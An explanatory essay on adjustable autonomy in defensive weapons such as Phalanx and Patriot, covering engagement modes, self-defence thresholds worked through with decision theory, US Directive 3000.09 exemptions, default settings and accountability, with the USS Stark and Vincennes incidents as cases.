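# Adjustable autonomy settings in weapons: self-defence thresholds, defaults, escalation by operators, and accountability

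## What can be adjusted in a weapon that can fire by itself

Some weapons can find an object, classify it as a threat and fire at it without a human command at the moment of firing. The longest-serving ones defend places such as a warship, an air base or a city under missile attack. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile and the US Navy's Aegis, which links a ship's radars to its missiles, date from the 1980s. Both have a mode in which the machine runs the whole engagement, from detecting an object to firing at it and assessing the result. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that this mode is needed because a large raid of aircraft or missiles would overwhelm human operators. He adds that crews can quickly return both systems to human control, which matters most when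 friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

Designers make a weapon's freedom to fire adjustable so that it can cope with both situations. Engineers set the highest degree of autonomy the machine can technically use, and commanders decide how much of that to permit on a given patrol. An operator may change the setting again within minutes, so officials at home have to judge in advance whether the whole range is acceptable. These people often misunderstand one another because "more autonomy" can mean at least four different adjustments.

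### One engagement, step by step

A ship's close-in gun is a compact example of the sequence. The best-known model, the American Phalanx, puts a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun and its own radars on a single mount. It is the ship's last defence against an incoming missile.

The radar first detects an echo. Software joins successive echoes into a track, which represents a single moving object with a position, speed and heading. The software then classifies the track, for instance as a fast, low flier rather than a slow aircraft. Identifying the object is harder because it requires establishing what the object is and whose it is. A warship's other sensors may help by querying a transponder or recognising a radar signal, but the gun on its own relies mostly on the object's motion. The next step is the decision whether to fire at this object now. The gun then fires, while its radar follows both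 the target and the outgoing rounds and corrects the aim. Last, the system assesses whether the target is still coming, and if it is, the gun fires again.

The military calls this a "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain". At every step, a designer can require a human to act, allow a human to object, or leave humans out. On the gun, nobody expects a sailor to detect or track by hand. At the classifying and identifying steps, a sailor may be able to correct a label, for example by marking a track as friendly. Most of the argument concerns the decision to fire. The last step gets less attention than it deserves. Someone has to settle beforehand whether an operator's consent to one burst covers a second if the first misses.

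How much a human can contribute depends on how much time there is. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 5 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the ship's gun can hit targets within 1.5 kilometres. The missile needs about 12 seconds to come into range and another 5 to reach the ship, so an operator can take 6 seconds to look and consent without delaying the gun. If the missile flies at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, it comes into range after 5 seconds and strikes roughly 2 seconds later. The same 6 seconds then use up nearly half of the time in which the gun could have fired. The case for letting the gun fire by itself is therefore strong against some threats and weak against others, which is one argument for making the setting adjustable.

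### Four kinds of setting

The engagement mode determines whether a human must act before the weapon fires. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement and holds fire until a human consents. In automatic mode, it fires on any object that meets its criteria unless a human stops it. When people ask whether a weapon is autonomous, they are usually asking about its engagement mode.

The criteria determine which objects qualify as targets. For a close-in gun, they mostly concern motion, including whether the object is approaching the ship, its speed and height, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. The criteria for longer-range weapons may also include the type of object. Some work describes target-recognition software that compares an object's features with a library of approved targets and does not attack if it finds no match. Changing the criteria can matter as much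 as changing the mode. If a crew leaves its gun in automatic mode but lowers the minimum speed from 200 metres per second to 60, a helicopter flying towards the ship now qualifies as a target.

The confidence required before firing, meaning the minimum probability that the object meets the criteria, is a separate setting. Suppose the minimum speed is 250 metres per second and the radar's first estimate is 260, with a standard error of 20. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability that the object is above the minimum speed is about 69 per cent, so a gun that requires 90 per cent has to wait. If further echoes leave the estimate at 260 but reduce the error to 7, the probability rises to about 92 per cent and the gun may fire, but the missile is closer by then. In many systems, operators never see such a percentage. The equivalent choice may be built into the software, for example as the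 number of consecutive echoes that must line up before the computer treats them as a track.

The adjustable settings also include limits on area, time and number of shots. A gun has arcs into which it may not fire, a maximum range and a limit on the length of a burst. Such limits matter much more for weapons that search for targets. According to Work, an American loitering missile called the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and a new weak point.

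A tight setting of one kind can make up for a loose setting of another. The clearest case in Work's history is CAPTOR, a 1979 deep-water mine that held a torpedo. Once the navy had laid and activated it, the mine operated without any human involvement. Work still rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, because the mine responded only to submarines with a particular acoustic signature, no civilian objects were down there, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. The target criteria and the location made up for the lack of human consent. This argument is good for the deep sea in the Cold War, but it applies poorly to a gun on a ship near an airport, where the traffic is mixed and an innocent aircraft can briefly move like a hostile one.

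### What the official categories catch

US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen, but it may do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking, identifying and ranking targets and timing the shot.

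A "specific target group" is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. The phrase is still broad. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 submunitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each picks its own vehicle. Work explains that the Pentagon counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, gives a harder example. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear from the directive whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one as members of the group the commander chose.

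Outside the Pentagon, most people describe human control of these weapons in terms of a loop. A weapon with a human "in the loop", roughly the semi-autonomous category, completes a task and waits for a person to act before it continues. A weapon with a human "on the loop", roughly the operator-supervised category, proceeds by itself while a person watches and can abort. Work points out that the US directive mandates neither, though many readers assume it does. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately open because the right level varies with circumstances. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring".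 A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

An adjustable weapon fits these categories awkwardly. The close-in gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode but behaves like a semi-autonomous one in semi-automatic mode. The directive classes weapons with both kinds of mode as autonomous, though it exempts certain defensive systems from the senior review that others face. However, it defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon by its makers' intent that it be used only on targets an operator has picked. A drone that is technically able to act alone but never allowed to arguably meets both definitions.

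Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. If that is right, design and operating procedure keep the drone semi-autonomous. A procedure is easier to change than an airframe, so anyone reviewing such a weapon would want to know whether its design or its operating procedure limits its autonomy.

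Other governments and organisations define autonomous weapons differently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected twelve official definitions, which disagree about whether the ship's gun counts. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets, so it would include a gun in automatic mode. Norway in 2017 distinguished autonomous weapons from highly automatic ones that work within tight limits of space and time, which would probably exclude the gun. China's 2018 list of characteristics includes the impossibility of stopping the device once it has started, so a gun with a working hold-fire control does not qualify. The American definitions may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)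 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September 2026, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording.

### Why a single level of autonomy misleads

Engineers have long tried to replace such categories with a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed the most influential one in 1978. In the form that later writers usually give, its ten levels run as follows:

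1. The human does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
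9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its program calls for that.
10. The computer acts and takes no account of the human.

The scale is useful mainly for separating consent (level 5) from veto (level 6), which is the difference between the gun's semi-automatic and automatic modes. But the gun can move from level 6 to level 7 while it stays in automatic mode, because the level also depends on how long the operator has to object. An operator watching the gun has some 12 seconds to object before it fires at the slower missile in the earlier example, and 5 seconds for the faster one. If the radar detects the faster missile late, the operator may have no time to object and learn of the shot only by hearing it.

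Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They observed that the ten levels mostly describe selecting an action, which is one of four functions a machine can perform. The others are acquiring information, analysing it and carrying out the action. They argued that designers can automate each function to a different degree, and that these degrees can change during use. When choosing the degrees, designers should first consider the effects on the humans, such as their workload and grasp of the situation, and then the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong outcome would do.

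On this model, a close-in gun in semi-automatic mode has very high automation in acquiring and analysing information, a middling level in selecting the action, and high automation in carrying it out. "Level 5" describes only the selection and leaves out that the consenting operator is looking at a track and a label produced by the machine, often with no independent way to check them in the time available. Such consent means less than consent from someone who can see the aircraft. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, whose conclusions Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, similarly concluded in 2018 that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy, and that a general threshold based on technical criteria alone would be hard to define. In a chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, which Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez go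 further, concluding that a high level of automation is not even desirable for many tasks and that the best designs combine human and automatic control.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, wanted to stop using levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that levels imply that a vehicle operates at only one level at a time and that each level is harder to build than the one below. The board recommended that designers state explicitly which functions belong to the human and which to the machine, and let that division vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved.

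This seems right as advice to designers, and the gun supports it. Its level does not change when a crew lowers the minimum target speed or widens the firing arc, though either step may expose more innocent aircraft to fire. The objection is weaker when the scale is used only for the decision to shoot. Whether the machine needs an operator's approval to fire or fires unless an operator stops it is a real distinction that rules can refer to, and a full chart of functions can obscure it.

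The adjustable quantity has no official name. "Tunable self-defence parameter" and "self-defence threshold" are descriptions, not standard terms. The second means the level of evidence of attack at which a system may fire to protect itself or what it guards. A console is unlikely to have a single dial for this. A crew can make its gun readier to fire by switching the mode, relaxing the criteria, accepting less confidence, widening the bounds, or combining these, so two ships that both report "automatic" may have very different settings. The directive's language for testers comes closest to describing this. It uses the term "operating state" for a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, and refers to a matrix showing which states can change into which. A gun with two modes, three speed brackets, three confidence levels and four choices of firing arc has 72 such states, and good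 behaviour in one of them is only partial evidence of how the gun will behave in the other 71.

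## Setting the threshold for self-defence

A crew choosing among those 72 states first has to know what the weapon protects. A Phalanx on a destroyer protects the sailors around it. A Patriot battery protects an air base or a city, which may be some miles from the launchers. A gun on an uncrewed patrol boat protects only the boat, so if it fails to fire, the navy loses equipment but no crew. People call all of this "self-defence", but the reasons for firing early are much weaker for the uncrewed boat, even if its gun runs the same software as the destroyer's.

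### Personal, unit and national self-defence

Lawyers divide self-defence by who is entitled to it. Personal self-defence is an individual's right to use force to save their own life. Unit self-defence is a commander's right, and in American practice also a duty, to protect the unit and friendly forces nearby. National self-defence belongs to states, and Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves it "if an armed attack occurs". A machine holds none of these rights, because it is not a person, a commander or a state. A captain whose ship's gun shoots down a missile is exercising unit self-defence through the gun, but a commander whose uncrewed boat fires at something approaching it is using force to protect military property.

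Self-defence matters most where there is no declared enemy. In a war, forces may attack enemy fighters and equipment because of what they are, without waiting to be attacked. On a peacetime patrol, or against an unidentified object, a commander needs a specific reason to use force. The US standing rules of engagement, the permanent instructions on when American forces may use force, recognise two: a hostile act, which is an attack under way, and hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent attack. Under the 2005 version, the people on the spot judge what is imminent, using all the facts they have at the time.

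Either trigger permits only force that is necessary and proportionate. The international lawyer Agata Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, explains what these conditions require of states. Force is necessary if peaceful means would not stop the attack, if the response comes soon enough to count as defence rather than reprisal, and if its only purpose is to end the attack. Proportionality limits the scale of the response. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice refused to regard the destruction of two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft as a proportionate response to a mine that had badly damaged one American warship without sinking it. A captain applies the same tests on a smaller scale. Firing is unnecessary if a warning or a change of course would end the danger, and sinking a second boat is disproportionate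 if sinking the first would end it.

Kleczkowska finds no legal ground for ruling out autonomous weapons in self-defence altogether. On her account, the lawfulness of a shot depends mainly on how people programmed the weapon and whether they switched it on in suitable circumstances, because the machine only carries out those choices. Whoever sets the self-defence threshold is therefore making a legal judgement, perhaps months before the shot and without knowing which aircraft it will apply to.

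### Why a missile is easier to encode than an intention

Most of these legal questions are easy when a missile is already in flight. The attack has begun, even though nothing has been hit. Kleczkowska calls shooting the missile down "interceptive" self-defence, and she considers systems built for that purpose indisputably legal, including Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles. Nobody can warn a missile off or negotiate with it, nobody is aboard, and destroying it only stops the attack. The designer only has to encode a physical description, such as a small, fast object on a course that ends at the ship. Her argument for the legality of such systems in general is convincing, but for any particular shot the crew still needs good reason to believe that the object is a missile.

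Hostile intent concerns what a person means to do. In October 2000, two men brought a small boat alongside the destroyer USS Cole in Aden harbour and blew it up, killing 17 sailors. In July 2012, a security team on an American supply ship, the USNS Rappahannock, fired on a small boat approaching it off Dubai and killed an Indian fisherman. Both boats would have appeared on radar as small craft approaching a large ship, so radar alone could not have shown which one was attacking.

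Software can infer intent only from indirect signs, such as how near a boat has come, whether it turned after a radio call, or whether an aircraft has pointed its targeting radar at the ship. All of these have innocent explanations, since a fisherman may not be listening on that channel and a pilot may be lost. People misread such signs too, as both incidents show, so the difficulty of reading them does not prove that a machine would do worse. But a lookout can notice something nobody thought to list, such as nets on the deck, while software works with the inputs and categories its designers gave it.

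Kleczkowska reports similar objections from other writers, including the worry that a machine might mistake a frightened civilian's nervous behaviour for a threat. To satisfy necessity, the weapon would also have to judge how far life was at risk and choose alternatives to lethal force, such as negotiation or capture, but a close-in gun can only fire or hold fire. She concludes that states should not use autonomous weapons for anticipatory strikes, where the attack is still only a threat.

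A sensible crew might set its gun to fire automatically at objects that move like missiles but require consent for boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. Cheap attack drones make that distinction harder to set. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at under 200 kilometres per hour, about as fast as a light aircraft, so a minimum speed high enough to prevent automatic fire on the aircraft would also prevent it on the drone.

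### A formula for the threshold

Any criterion for firing implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is, even if nobody has stated it. Decision theory can make that view explicit. Let p be the probability that the object is attacking. Let C_false be the harm from shooting something harmless, and C_miss the harm from letting a real attack through. Assume for the moment that a shot always stops an attacker and that an attacker always hits if the crew holds fire.

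If the crew fires, it makes a mistake only when the object is harmless, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds fire, it makes a mistake only when the attack is real, so the expected cost of holding is p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the self-defence threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the unit does not matter.

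Suppose, using invented figures, that a missed attack does 100 units of harm and a wrongful shot does 2, perhaps because the most likely harmless object is a stray drone. The threshold is then 2/102, or about 2 per cent, so a crew that sees a 3 per cent chance of attack should fire. If the harmless object may instead be an airliner, and a wrongful shot does 290 units of harm, the threshold rises to 290/390, or about 74 per cent.

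The figure of 290 matches the death toll from July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. American officers in the Gulf also had to consider the opposite mistake. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

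The threshold for firing is higher when the gun is less reliable. If a shot stops a real attacker only half the time, firing prevents only half of C_miss on average, and the airliner threshold rises from 74 to about 85 per cent. The formula also treats a decision to hold fire as final, although a crew can often wait for more radar echoes and then decide again.

Agreeing on how to weigh the harms is harder than doing the algebra. To compare 290 with 100, somebody has to decide whether a stranger's life counts as much as a sailor's, and how much to add for the war that a wrongful shot might start. The Department of Defense's directive gives no such figures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. In the formula, this gives a wrongful shot a finite weight,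 but the Pentagon leaves the size of that weight open. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so that office would be a natural place to look for the missing numbers.

### Quiet periods and raids

No sensor measures p directly. How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of tracked objects that are attackers. Suppose the software raises an alarm for 99 per cent of attackers and for 1 per cent of harmless objects. These rates are also invented, and they are optimistic. The table compares a quiet day with a raid.

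| | Quiet day | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects among 1,000 tracks | 1 | 100 |
| Expected alarms for attackers | about 1 | 99 |
| Expected alarms for harmless objects | about 10 | 9 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 9% | about 92% |
| Fire on an alarm if the threshold is 2%? | Yes | Yes |
| Fire on an alarm if the threshold is 74%? | No | Yes |

Where airliners fly, a gun that shoots at every alarm is dangerous on the quiet day but reasonable in the raid, even with the same settings. In both cases it fires at about ten harmless objects in every thousand tracks, and an airliner within range runs the same 1 per cent risk. It is reasonable in the raid because it then stops 99 attackers.

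Better software could meet the 74 per cent threshold even on the quiet day if it cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,900 with no loss of detection. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match or a longer observation, but the gun then misses more attackers or fires later.

Another remedy is to require a second alarm before firing, which helps only if the two sensors don't always make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, a second alarm on the quiet day raises the chance that an attack is real from 9 to 91 per cent. If both sensors rely on the same faulty track, the chance stays at 9 per cent, even though the second alarm looks like confirmation to the operator. A fault that mislabels one aircraft climbing out of an airport may also mislabel every aircraft that takes off after it.

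Enemies will also try to make the test results obsolete. An attacker who learns the criteria can imitate an airliner's flight pattern, or send decoys until the gun runs out of ammunition. The Department of Defense lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure and requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can try only the tricks they think of.

The base rate is a guess. If 10 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile instead of 1, the share of alarms that are real rises from 9 per cent to half. A captain who has just received an intelligence warning could honestly believe either base rate, and a frightened crew may believe a higher one. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing a bad setting than for finding the right one. If a commander wants automatic mode on a quiet patrol near an airport, a reviewer can ask what base rate and what weighting of the possible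 harms would justify it, and some answers will be plainly unbelievable.

### The Pentagon's exemptions for local defence

US policy also treats emergencies differently, but it does so by describing situations and not by calculating probabilities. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts a weapon that defends people from this review if its intended use meets all of these conditions:

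- Operators supervise it and can stop it.
- It selects and engages only "materiel targets", which means equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence, intercepting attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks". In ordinary language, these are attacks that leave very little time or come in numbers meant to overwhelm the defence.
- It protects either a fixed installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship or vehicle, with personnel on board.

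The weapon may be part of a network, and one that defends an installation may be located elsewhere. These conditions suit the Patriot battery and the destroyer's gun well. They also fit the arithmetic for saturation attacks, in which most alarms are real. They fit less well for time-critical attacks, because a single fast object on a quiet day leaves the crew little time, but the short time does not make the object more likely to be hostile.

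A separate exemption from senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". It does not mention local defence or time-critical or saturation attacks, and the directive's flow chart for deciding which weapons need review also omits these conditions. On its face, the rule is therefore looser for an uncrewed boat than for a crewed destroyer. The boat's gun could be designed to shoot at a single slow drone, with plenty of time for a human decision, and still not need senior review.

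The exemption for uncrewed craft was new in 2023. The 2012 directive had exempted only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says the new directive does not radically change the old policy, and calls it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The first judgement seems fair for the policy as a whole, but it understates the change for uncrewed craft.

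Operator supervision may still be a serious limit. Operators must be able to stop the weapon even when it fails, and the Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An operator ashore cannot stop a boat's gun once the link is lost. The definitions therefore suggest that a boat that keeps choosing targets after losing contact is no longer operator-supervised and falls outside the exemption. The directive does not state this outright, so a reviewer should ask the designers how they interpret it.

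Neither exemption covers a weapon that selects human beings as targets, so a sentry gun that fires at intruders on foot would need senior review. But a helicopter or a speedboat counts as equipment even when people are inside it, so an exempt weapon can target one and kill everyone aboard. For the same reason, the condition does not protect the passengers of a misidentified airliner.

An exempt weapon must still pass tests and a legal review, and its users must still follow the rules of engagement. Commanders may not use it outside the conditions of the exemption without the approval from which the weapon was exempt. A crew could take an adjustable weapon outside those conditions by changing a setting, without modifying any hardware. Suppose a navy fields a gun to defend its destroyers against missile raids, and a captain then sets it to engage slow boats on a routine patrol. That use falls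 outside the exemption because the gun is no longer intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks.

In a networked defence, the threshold may be set in command software rather than in the gun. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike increasingly takes place there. If a command system determines which tracks count as attacks and sends them to several guns, a reviewer who examines each gun separately will miss the setting that matters most. The Pentagon could address this in the yearly review required by the White House memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive.

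### Does an empty machine need to defend itself?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks an uncrewed machine should wait much longer than a soldier before firing. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, partly because they need not protect themselves. If a car approaches a checkpoint too fast, a soldier who waits to see whether it stops may be killed, so both fear and prudence are reasons to shoot early. A robot can let the car come close, or even let the car hit it. Arkin thinks commanders could sacrifice the robot in situations where a soldier would have to shoot. The lawyer Marco Sassóli, whom Kleczkowska quotes, similarly observes that a robot "has no survival instinct".

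Arkin's argument lowers C_miss in the formula. Suppose that losing the empty patrol boat counts as a harm of 1, where a successful attack on a crewed ship counted as 100. If a wrongful shot counts as 2, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 67 per cent. If it counts as 290, the threshold rises from 74 per cent to more than 99 per cent, and the boat should practically never fire at anything that could be an airliner. The true gap between crewed and uncrewed craft may be wider still, because rescuing a lost crew puts others at risk, and nobody would mount a large rescue for a drone. The rescue of two airmen whose F-15E was shot down over Iran in April 2026 involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS.

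The argument depends on the robot being the only thing at risk. If the boat is guarding a convoy, a missed attack may kill people in the convoy, so C_miss rises again. Arkin has identified an opportunity for restraint, but a machine that feels no fear will show restraint only if its settings require it. Its designers choose the threshold, and they can make it defend itself as readily as a nervous sentry would.

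There is also a reasonable case for defending some uncrewed craft. They can be expensive. The RQ-4 surveillance drone that Iran shot down near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019 was worth more than $100 million. They can also carry secrets. Iran captured a stealthy American RQ-170 in 2011 and later claimed to have copied it. Losing them can indirectly endanger people, since a fleet without its scouts may not see the next attack coming. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to an estimate given by CSIS, and an army that relies on them that heavily cannot treat every loss as trivial.

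Suppose these considerations raise the weight given to losing the boat from 1 to 20. The threshold then falls to about 9 per cent where a wrongful shot has a weight of 2, but it is still about 94 per cent where that weight is 290. A valuable machine may therefore shoot fairly readily at small drones, but it should still hold fire in nearly every case where people may be aboard the target. A single threshold for all targets would be badly wrong for one of these cases.

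An automatic response is hardest to justify when the threat is seizure. In August 2022, an Iranian naval vessel in the Gulf took an American Saildrone, a small uncrewed sailing craft with cameras and other sensors, under tow. The US Navy, which said the craft held no classified information, sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released it after some hours. A gun on the Saildrone could have prevented the tow only by firing on a crewed ship. Yet under the exemption that the Pentagon adopted five months later, such a gun could be exempt from senior review if an operator supervised it and it targeted the ship rather than the sailors.

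## Choosing the default setting

A threshold works only in modes that apply it, and for most of a weapon's service life nobody is actively choosing the mode, so the default applies. Designers have to set at least four defaults, which cover delivery, start-up, a lost communications link and an operator who gives no input. They can easily make one of these cautious and leave another permissive.

### Four defaults and what they cost

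Many units keep a weapon's factory settings because changing them takes training and paperwork. If a gun arrives in semi-automatic mode with narrow target criteria, a navy has to loosen those settings deliberately. A ship sent to sea in a hurry may therefore face its first raid with a crew that has never practised in automatic mode. A gun delivered in automatic mode is ready for the raid, but then the manufacturer's engineers have in effect decided how much risk to impose on passing airliners.

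Weapons start up often, because they restart after maintenance, crashes and power cuts. Suppose a ship loses power for a few seconds during a raid. If the gun restarts in semi-automatic mode, it holds fire until someone consents, and the crew may not realise that it has stopped firing by itself. Restarting in automatic mode would let it resume firing during the raid, but would be dangerous if a technician later switched the gun on in harbour as a helicopter approached. Designers can have the gun restore the setting in force before the power failed, but the next watch may then be left with a setting chosen for a different threat.

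The lost-link default matters most for uncrewed weapons, most of which need a continuous connection to fly, navigate and fire. CSIS notes that they crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that connection. A drone that holds fire and turns for home after losing its link is safe for bystanders, but the enemy can stop its attack with just a jammer. If the drone keeps choosing targets instead, jamming cuts off its operator, the only person who could stop it.

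Designers can compromise by letting the drone finish an attack on a target that a human has already approved, but not pick a new one. Whether this is reasonable depends on how old the approval is. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour loses its link 5 kilometres from the target, the approval is 3 minutes old when the drone arrives. If it loses the link at 50 kilometres, the approval is half an hour old, and the approved truck may now be parked beside a bus. A time limit on approval therefore matters as much as the mode.

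An operator may also have a working link but give no input, perhaps because they are still looking, disagree, have left the room or are dead. If the system treats silence as refusal, the ship is lost if a real missile arrives while the console is empty. A system can instead treat silence as consent after a countdown, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it will then kill anyone the operator would have spared with more time.

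Designers can also make automatic mode lapse after, say, 30 minutes unless someone renews it. That prevents a crew from leaving it on by mistake. But operators get tired of reminders and disable them. On the frigate USS Stark in 1987, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the operator of the electronic-warfare console had turned off the audible missile warning because it went off too easily.

### A legal default of high human control

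Two Italian scholars, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, propose a default of another sort. Theirs is a rule of international law about how much control people must keep over a weapon, not a setting on a console. They use five levels, slightly modified from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
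3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Their default is level 1 or 2 for every weapon, unless states have agreed on a different level for a particular weapon and use. Even a ship's gun that always waits for a sailor's approval would need an agreed exception, because semi-automatic mode is level 3.

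Amoroso and Tamburrini base this default on three roles they give the human. The first is to catch mistakes that only a machine would make, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich, as image-recognition software did in adversarial tests. The second is to answer for crimes. Criminal convictions generally require proof of intent or knowledge, so if nobody could have predicted what the weapon would attack, the commander, the programmer and the reviewer all have a plausible defence. The third is to make decisions about killing, because they hold that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to make them. Since nobody can reliably predict how such weapons will behave in a confused battle, they want tight control in any case that states have not considered.

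The exceptions would be if-then rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Supervision at level 4 would be enough for weapons that only defend against equipment in sufficiently orderly surroundings, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome in their intended use. Level 3 would be enough for targets that people chose during planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Loitering, machine learning and swarming would require more human control. Level 5 would be ruled out unless the limits on time and area were so tight that a person was still clearly choosing the target.

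The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants different rules for different weapons. Its 2021 position would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design, and would restrict the others. States could then use a new kind of anti-equipment weapon if they observed the restrictions, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach would require them to keep it at level 1 or 2 until other states agreed to a less strict level.

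The main objection is that exceptions grow. In 2023 the Pentagon added the defence of uncrewed craft to its 2012 list of exemptions. A phrase such as "sufficiently structured" has no measurable limit, so a navy could apply it to an empty ocean and then to a busy strait. Practice can also loosen within an exception, as it did when Patriot crews came to treat automatic mode as normal. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that faster attacking weapons will reduce supervision to a formality, and faster attacks are also the standard argument for another exception.

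The proposed requirement that states agree to each exception would slow the growth in exceptions. But it would also let a few governments block an exception for guns that navies have relied on for decades, so those navies have little reason to join a treaty. Giving every exception an expiry date would address the growth more directly, because a government would have to defend the exception again with evidence of how crews had used it. A single country could do this in its own weapons reviews without waiting for a treaty.

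### Two ships with their defences down

The usual evidence against cautious defaults comes from two warships. An Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the first, the Stark, with two Exocet missiles on the evening of 17 May 1987. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, completed the following month, found that the ship's Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack (U.S. Navy, 2018). The sailor assigned to it had left the console at about 20:50 to go to the toilet, with a supervisor's permission, and it was unattended when the first missile hit at about 21:09. If the console were empty for 19 minutes in every four-hour watch, about 8 per cent of randomly timed attacks would come during those gaps.

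One fire-control radar was also in stand-by. The crew had launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar, but armed them only seconds before the first hit, and the ship fired nothing.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He also said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck, which conflicts with the U.S. Navy's finding that it never left stand-by.

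Sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that in manual mode the gun would not have fired by itself but should have sounded an alarm. One of them, from industry, disputed Brindel's reason, saying a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving at missile speed. Pentagon officials declined to discuss whether the Stark's gun could tell targets apart well enough.

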